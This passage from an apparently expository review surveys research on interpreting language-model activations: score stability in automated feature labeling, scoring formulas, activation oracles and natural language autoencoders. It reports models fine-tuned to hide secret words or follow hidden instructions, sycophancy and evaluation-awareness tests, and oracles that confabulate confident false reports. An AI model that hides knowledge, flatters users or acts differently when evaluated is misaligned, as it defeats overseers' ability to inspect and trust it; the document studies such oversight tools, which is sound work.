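They then varied one part of the pipeline at a time. The corpus was the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code. They drew five random sets of 10 passages from the 100 that most strongly activated the feature. The labeling model was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini. To vary the wording, they compared each label with three paraphrases. They also compared three SAE architectures.

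To measure stability they used the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variance between features is 0.04. If each feature's score varies across repeated analyses with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance within features is 0.01 and the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If that standard deviation is 0.4 instead, the variance within features is 0.16 and the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features do.

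The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Example draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labeling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

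Simulation and purity scores became useless for telling features apart when a new sample was drawn from the same corpus. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than random choices would. Fuzzing scores were unstable even when only the wording changed. However, they averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia-160M, close to chance, so there may have been few real differences between features to measure.

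Van der Ben and colleagues also report that the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and SAE architecture for less than 7%. The detailed table in their appendix gives 50% and 2%, but the draw mattered far more than the architecture in both sets of figures. In that table, the shares for the four pipeline choices and the architecture add up to about 100%. They can't be shares of all the variation in scores, because that would leave nothing for stable differences between features.

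The draw effect is suspiciously large. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With about 240 features newly selected at random for each draw, the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B. Something probably changed for all features at once, and the paper names the test passages as a possible cause. Such a shift would inflate the share of variance assigned to the draw, but it wouldn't reorder the features, so it can't explain why the top ten changed.

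The labels changed less than their scores. For one feature, three of the five draws led to the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. An analyst who checked only whether the labels agreed would have considered this feature very stable. Across all features, the labels from different draws had an average similarity of 0.89 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

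That similarity measure can be high even when labels differ in meaning. Depending on the corpus, the labels for one Apertus-8B feature mentioned headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions or assembly code, yet their average similarity was 0.81. High similarity therefore does not guarantee a stable score or interpretation.

A feature's label can also change from one corpus to another while its scores stay high. Another Apertus-8B feature received four different labels: headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on the code corpus. Its simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. Each label was tested on the corpus it came from, so a good score doesn't show which label, if any, describes the feature in general. The same problem occurred in the BERT illusion, where human annotators wrote the labels instead of language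 models.

Such a change can also reflect a real property of the feature. One Pythia-160M feature seemed to detect bacteria in the Pile and computer viruses in code, with similar scores for both. A feature that responds to infection in a broad sense would get both labels.

The size of each share also depends on which alternatives the researchers tried. Their corpora ranged from web text to code, but their two labeling models were similarly capable, so the small share for the labeling model doesn't show that this choice rarely matters. They tested one layer of each model and used the same scorer throughout.

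They also studied the reliability of the scores, not their accuracy. A score can be stable but wrong, for instance if the scorer always overlooks the same kind of mistake.

### Can the scorer catch the labeling model's mistakes?

A scorer with the same biases as the labeling model can still expose a bad label, because the pipeline compares the scorer's predictions with real activations. Suppose the label is "dogs" but the feature detects fur. If the test includes hairless dogs and fur coats, the scorer will make wrong predictions and the label's score will fall.

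A shared prior is more of a problem when the label is vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. A scorer with the same associations as the labeling model may guess the intended meaning and give the label a high score, although a person would understand it differently.

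In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash was both the main labeling model and the scorer. It gave its own labels lower average simulation scores than those by GPT-4o-mini, with 0.740 against 0.753 on Pythia-160M and 0.672 against 0.709 on Apertus-8B. This rules out a large bias toward its own writing, but not mistakes that both models make. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC of purity on Pythia-160M fell from 0.65 to 0.46, although detection became slightly more stable.

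The choice of test examples can hide errors in a label, even when the scorer applies the label perfectly. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's labels had been scored on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the wrong label would almost always get a perfect score.

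In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring formulas with deliberately wrong labels. They started with the correct label for a unit, recorded as a list of the inputs it applies to. To make the label too narrow, they removed about half of those inputs at random. To make it too broad, they added random inputs, roughly doubling the list. A good formula should give both altered labels a lower score than the correct one. The table shows how often the score fell, averaged over vision and language models.

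| Scoring formula | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all examples | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap divided by total | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. For a unit that detects pets, "animal" and "pet" both fit every activating image, so they have the same recall. People who check a label only against the top examples are measuring recall. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". The formula in the last row, from *Network Dissection*, penalizes both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow.

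AUC is the probability that a random activating input gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. It often misses overly broad labels when a feature is rare, as SAE features usually are, because the inputs these labels wrongly include are a tiny part of all the inactive ones. Detection, which had the most stable scores overall, uses AUC on ten top passages and ten random ones. Its scores may be stable partly because it misses this kind of error.

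Real mistakes aren't random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced labels with real broader categories. In another test, they checked whether each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known functions. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and the maximum is 1, correlation scored 0.88 when it used all examples and 0.66 when it used only top and random ones. They describe their tests as a minimum requirement, so a formula that passes can still fail in other ways.

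A high score may not even require the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, applied simple rules to stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. One rule only counts the marked words and is given the number of marks in the incorrect examples. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels (chance is 0.5).

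This result means that 0.838 is not impressive in itself, but it doesn't prove that the language models used the same shortcut. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, a stored Llama scorer's performance didn't change. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label, which would serve the same purpose as the noise floor in the brain-scan studies.

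### Testing labels with new sentences and interventions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 had a score of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the labeled neurons reached. For each label, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fit the label.

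Only 64% of the phrases that fit a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the activating text fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The labels still carried some information, with an average F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons.

Across the 300 labels, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original score. All of these labels had high original scores, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. But the original score would not have helped an analyst pick the best of these labels.

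Lamsiyah and colleagues set a similar standard for SAE features in their survey. They consider selected activating examples alone to be weak evidence for a label. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples and *hard negatives*, inputs that resemble the labeled concept but shouldn't activate the feature. The label should also distinguish its feature from similar ones, since one description can fit several unrelated features.

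Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, and compared three ways of choosing the neurons.

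On most tasks, neurons chosen for their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the target model contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to them.

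Some of the labels may still be correct, because GPT-4 was describing what activates a neuron, not its effect on the output. A neuron can respond to years without helping the model calculate the next year. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted, so part of the failure may come from treating single neurons as the unit of explanation.

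## Language models that translate activations into text

A labeling model receives only the examples that activate a feature, while a verbalizer receives the activations themselves. The verbalizer could therefore report something that appears in no example, such as a fact the target model learned in training. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so a correct answer could come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations.

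### How activations enter the verbalizer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for each token at every layer. In *Patchscopes*, the researcher saves the target model's activation for one token, usually the last, and gives a second model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is". While the second model processes this sentence, the researcher replaces one of its activations with the saved one, and the model then completes the sentence. If the second model is a copy of the target, it needs no training.

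*LatentQA* methods train the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers, for example about the tone of an assistant instructed to talk like a pirate. The version discussed here receives the activations of every token in the input.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million more varied examples. Some were questions about an assistant's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest asked for the words just before or after the saved activations. Their verbalizers, called *activation oracles*, receive a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at a placeholder becomes

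h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the target's activation and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5. If v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). If v is (0, 2), the result is also (3, 9), so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size.

The formula gives the target's contribution the same length as the oracle's own activation. When Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) doubled the target's contribution in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the score for avoiding false details rose from 79% to 85%. They suspect the stronger signal helps overcome the oracle's prior.

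### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose a target model reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer, asked which country this person comes from, correctly answers Pakistan. The target may have learned this fact about him and encoded it in its activations. The activations may instead encode only the input text, from which the verbalizer recovers the name and guesses the country. Or the verbalizer may answer from its own knowledge and the wording of the question, without using the activations.

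Only the first explanation makes the answer a finding about what the target knows. Li and colleagues call such information *privileged*, meaning that researchers can get it from the target's internal states but not by prompting the target. Recovering the input from activations is called *text inversion*. The verbalizer often combines the recovered text with its own knowledge, since a recovered name is useful only to a model that associates it with a country.

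### When the text is enough

Li and colleagues first examined a test that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Its questions are about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The target and the verbalizer were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, an ordinary copy received the input text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

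| Fact | Text only | LatentQA-tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Dish's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only average was 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the tuned verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes. A high score on this test therefore isn't evidence of privileged information. The tuned verbalizer must still have used the activations, because it had no other way to learn which country or athlete the input mentioned.

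Li and colleagues next tested whether activations contain enough of the text to explain the scores. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations in layer 15. When this model received the activations of all tokens, its reconstructions were almost word for word. An ordinary Llama given only these reconstructions and the questions also averaged 0.64.

Reconstruction from a single token's activation was much rougher. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on the better of two such reconstruction models averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with many attempts at each question, but about 0.10 with one attempt from the same layer.

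These results show that text inversion could produce the verbalizers' scores, but they don't show that it did. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to test verbalizers on facts that the target model has learned and that nobody could guess from the text.

### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues created such facts in *PersonaQA*, a set of invented people with six attributes each, such as a country, a favorite food and a favorite sport. They trained target models on biographies and interviews about these people. They then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the verbalizer for one of that person's attributes.

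In the first version, the attributes followed stereotypes, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The second version shuffled the attributes, so he became a French skier. The third used made-up names and attributes. For example, Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball.

The LatentQA-tuned verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. The text-only model reached 36% in the first version, although the scoring disadvantaged its longer answers. With activations from the shuffled target, the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the facts the target had learned. Those answers were driven by a prior, since they persisted when the target's knowledge changed.

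The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, teaching fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The tuned verbalizer still gave the "right" favorite food 45% of the time. It averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, compared with 0.24 in a similar experiment in which both models had learned fantasy facts, so teaching the target made no visible difference.

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero here, but zero is too low for a chance level. This version had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list would be right at least 10% of the time by guessing. The 12% score for country may be no better than chance. But even a lucky guess named a country that the target had never encountered, so the content came from the verbalizer.

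Chance is a bigger problem for Patchscopes. The researchers inserted each activation into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers and counted a question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With independent guesses among ten answers, at least one output would be right 97% of the time (1 − 0.9³²). Real outputs are not independent guesses, but scores such as 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board game in the shuffled version mean little under this rule. Patchscopes was also unstable, as its average on the first test rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the calculations one after another instead of in parallel.

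The zero in the fantasy version may be partly because a model that has read only a name has not yet retrieved that person's favorite food. In the version with ten answers, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts were hard to read by any method. Li and colleagues studied only models of about 8 billion parameters and mainly question answering, though they report the same pattern in some other tasks.

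### Secret words

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best evidence that verbalizers can read a target's own knowledge. They used copies of a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to play a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. Their verbalizer, trained only on activations from the original model, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target followed a hidden instruction, which the verbalizer identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

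Neither text inversion nor general knowledge easily explains the secret-word result. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated the test with 20 words and four oracles. They point out that without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it would give the same answer for each and be right at most 5% of the time. Their oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and method. The answers were model-driven, because they changed with the target while the oracle stayed the same.

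It is less clear how far this extends to knowledge a model acquires in ordinary training. Fine-tuning a model on one secret may leave an unusually strong trace in its activations. To reduce this risk, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation, but they acknowledge that their target models are simpler than real models.

Their other tests were less decisive. The oracles also did well on seven kinds of classification absent from training, such as identifying a text's language or topic. This shows that their skills generalize, but an oracle could answer such questions just by recovering the text from the activations. On a new version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full training data. Oracles for a larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5, reached 35%, so the low scores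 Li and colleagues found are not a general limit.

### The same words in different contexts

Researchers can also test for text inversion by keeping a phrase the same and changing the text the target reads before it. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a target either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They inserted the same neutral phrase into the target's reasoning in both cases and asked the oracle whether the target was missing information.

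The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems and never identified the missing fact in the incomplete ones. The phrase's activations may have carried little information about what was missing, but the oracle's confident reports were still wrong. A specific claim that the evidence does not support is a *confabulation*, often called a hallucination in this literature. In another example, the target was solving a problem about ice cubes, and the oracle reported that the target was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

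They also asked the oracle about topics on which Chinese language models give censored answers. The oracle came from the same family of models and already knew the facts. It answered as well or better without any activations. The later workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends removing the activations in this way, called signal ablation, as a standard check.

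Other results were more favorable. When the oracle chose among four reasons why a target had changed course in its reasoning, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same tokens. The test had only 15 questions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that verbalizers trained by reconstruction gave different secret words for the same text when the target had a different secret.

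Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the poor results come from a tendency to answer "no". In a test for sycophancy, where a model adapts its answer to please the user, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only 50% of the time, which is chance. But the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was the correct answer, with an AUC of 0.83. The tendency to answer "no" can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC of at most 0.60 on their own sycophancy test.

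The training data may also encourage guessing. Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA questions with questions about what a target model would write next in its reasoning. Another language model wrote the new questions so that the preceding text would not reveal the answer but the activations plausibly might. This change produced the largest single improvement on their benchmark.

### What an oracle's confidence measures

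If an oracle's confidence were reliable, an analyst could discard answers that were probably confabulated. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of estimating that confidence on the secret-word task. In one, they prompted the oracle for a numerical confidence rating. In another, they sampled 20 answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. In a third, *forced choice*, they listed all 20 possible words and compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to each. The table gives the AUC for using each estimate to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance.

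| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUC, stated number | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The stated number was nearly always high, and one oracle output "100" almost every time. Forced choice worked best because most wrong free answers were generic words like "secret" or "password", which were not on the list of choices. The oracles had therefore received more information than their free answers contained.

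But the list is a strong prior, like the concept lists used to label features, and an analyst looking for an unknown secret can't write one. The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether its target believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed and averaged the results to cancel this effect.

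Filtering answers by whether samples agree doesn't require a list. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, which raised accuracy on secret words from 46.6% to 94.3%. Only 19.4% of the questions passed this filter, so it also removed more than half of the correct answers.

However, samples can also agree because the oracle's prior is strong. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number a target was about to produce, it answered "10" or "12" for one arithmetic problem after another, whatever the true result. A filter based on agreement could pass these answers with high confidence. With the 20 secret words, an oracle that always gave the same word would be right only 5% of the time, so its prior alone can't produce high accuracy. An analyst with a single unknown model doesn't have this safeguard, but could run the oracle on other targets and see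 whether the answer changes.

### Concepts an oracle learns to ignore

A verbalizer's training affects what it leaves out as well as what it invents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that already had a secret word. In the clearest case, oracles trained on a model with the same secret recovered it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for oracles trained on the original model.

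Some activations came from responses that contained hints, so some of the 94% may be guesses based on recovered clues. Those clues don't explain the differences between the oracles, because all the oracles faced the same test. The failure was also specific to each oracle's own word. When one target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and the "moon" oracle tended to miss "moon".

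Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect with other models and with behaviors such as a preference for Italian food. They suggest that an activation is roughly the sum of a part that changes with the input and a part that is always present. The answers in the oracle's training data depend only on the changing part, so the oracle learns to ignore the constant part. If the target already prefers Italian food during that training, the oracle learns to ignore that preference too.

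Bersia and Gaintseva's measurements fit this account. A probe could still read the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the information was present but did not appear in the answer. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability.

An oracle's failure to report a behavior can therefore also come from its prior. Training an oracle on the model under investigation may hide whatever is always present in that model. Researchers usually train oracles on an earlier version that lacks the behavior, but Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a version may not exist if the behavior developed gradually during training. Both studies used implanted behaviors, so the size of the effect in ordinary models is unknown.

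### Training against confabulation

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce confabulation by using separate models to read an activation and answer questions about it. The first model reconstructs the input text from a single activation without being given a question. The second answers questions from that reconstruction alone, so an analyst can check whether a claimed detail appears in the reconstruction. They also trained the first model to favor reconstructions that preserve the overall meaning, details, names and numbers.

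This preference training raised the average score for questions about the input from 0.458 to 0.608 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the best earlier verbalizer reached 0.492. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, reached 0.624 when it read the same Llama activations. Li and colleagues had little success when one model read another's activations, but the Qwen3-4B result means the cause was probably their training method rather than a basic obstacle.

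In a test with one-sentence medical summaries, the new method invented a patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for verbalizers trained to answer questions directly, but it recovered the right name only 3% of the time. Preference training doesn't explain the lower rate of invented names, which was already 6% before that training. A model that reconstructs text can leave out a name, which a verbalizer trained on questions almost never does.

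The preference training also had drawbacks. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information about the patient. More than a quarter of the reconstructions in the main test consisted largely of repeated phrases. The method's explicit goal is also text inversion, and its training rewards the verbalizer only for reporting what was in the input, not for reporting any other information in the target model.

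## Natural language autoencoders and the text they start from

To train a verbalizer on questions, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that removes this requirement. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to write descriptions from which a second model, the *reconstructor*, can rebuild the activation. The two models form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which resembles an SAE except that the activation passes through English text instead of a list of active features.

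Both models first learn from summaries by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and those summaries are part of the analyst's prior. That prior can therefore influence the descriptions, even though reconstruction seems to test them, since text unrelated to the activation would not help rebuild it.

### How an NLA learns

Both models begin as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. They learn in two stages:

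1. In the *warm start*, the researchers cut texts off at random points and save the target model's activation for the last token. Claude reads the same text and lists the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Training favors the descriptions that lead to the most accurate reconstructions, and the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

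The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than predicting the average activation every time. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

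Claude writes the summaries without seeing the activations. It is instructed to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this wording is leading and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The verbalizer learns to describe every activation in the style of these summaries, and that style persists to the end of training. If a description mentions what the model expects next, that wording is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains an expectation.

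### Why the description need not be true

The FVE compares the original activations with the reconstructed ones and does not check the text. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cats" for every activation about dogs and "dogs" for every activation about cats. A reconstructor that had learned the swap would rebuild the activations perfectly, but a human reader would be wrong every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved more generally that any consistent relabeling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no such score can establish what a person learns from the text.

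Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without revealing anything about its plot.

The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor does not depend on exact wording or order. But this test would not expose the swap of cats and dogs, because the altered descriptions would still make the same false claim.

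### Changing Claude's summaries

Two researchers tested the influence of the summaries by changing them while keeping the target model and the rest of the training the same, which comes close to varying the prior alone. They used Anthropic's published code and the small language model Qwen2.5-7B.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, the sentence was gone. Descriptions could contain at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

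The researchers then asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. The training evidently removes material from the prior that carries no information about the activation. False statements are a harder case because they can differ from one activation to the next.

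In the third experiment, Claude had to replace its observations with false ones. For a text about a Latin American textile workshop, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model later checked the verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new texts against those texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims. The resulting rate is listed in the table as "plausible claims".

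| Starting summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap in reconstruction, but the NLA with the ordinary start still made about 11 times as many plausible claims. An analyst who saw only the final FVEs would have had almost no reason to prefer one NLA over the other. The accuracy of a description depended much more on Claude's summaries than on how well the description rebuilt the activation. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less accurate than they had been after the warm start.

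The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the false summaries were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything around the quotation. In the textile example, it correctly gave the last word as "wheat" but claimed that the word belonged to a numbered list of grains. Both NLAs still did this after training. When a text about exercise equipment broke off at "exer", both descriptions contained that fragment and mentioned exercise, but got most other details wrong.

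The last words of the text carry much of the information needed for reconstruction. In a side experiment, an NLA whose starting summaries contained only the final paragraph, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar result for another model, Qwen3-8B, where a reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached 0.64. A verbalizer that quoted the ending correctly could therefore get a high score while inventing the rest.

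The second explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent the same kind of falsehood about the same kind of text, the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which activations, as in the swap of cats and dogs. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers would need to test false summaries that also misquote the last words. If the FVE stayed near 0.68, the pattern of falsehoods would have to carry the information.

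The size of the effect may differ in larger models. The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, made considerably more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which is another sign that FVE is a poor guide to truth.

### Better reconstruction, more false claims

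Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation, because removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. When Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*).

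A language model split each description into separate claims and checked each one against the text that the target model had read. Across four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 92.6%, close to the rate in the experiment with ordinary starting summaries.

During training, confabulation and reconstruction rose together, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. But the confabulation measure also counts writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, and any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. So the correlations do not show that better reconstruction causes false claims, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two have to go together.

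The descriptions also became more useful. Lek and colleagues gave them to another language model, which had to answer questions about the original text without seeing it. For each description, they also supplied one from a closely related text with a different answer. At the start of reinforcement learning, the right description typically made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred steps, this rose to 3 to 11 times.

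A description can be both informative and false. For the text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", the description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it included the invented names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames resemble Grizzell, so even the invented names may reflect something in the activation.

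Part of the confabulation comes from the training objective, which is also the analyst's choice. The standard objective rewards one best guess at the activation. Suppose the activation could point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The average of the four directions is zero, so no single guess is better than any other. A description that ruled out up and down would remove half the possibilities but earn no extra reward, because the average of right and left is also zero.

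*Flow-NLA*, Lek and colleagues' proposed alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In the example, knowing that the direction is horizontal would now help. The table compares the two objectives on the same target models. "Correct answers" is the average over 12 kinds of question about the text.

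| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, standard | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The new objective reduced unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points without making the descriptions less informative on these questions, but most claims were still unsupported. The researchers acknowledge that technical differences between the training runs may account for some of the reduction.

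### False claims that help the reconstructor

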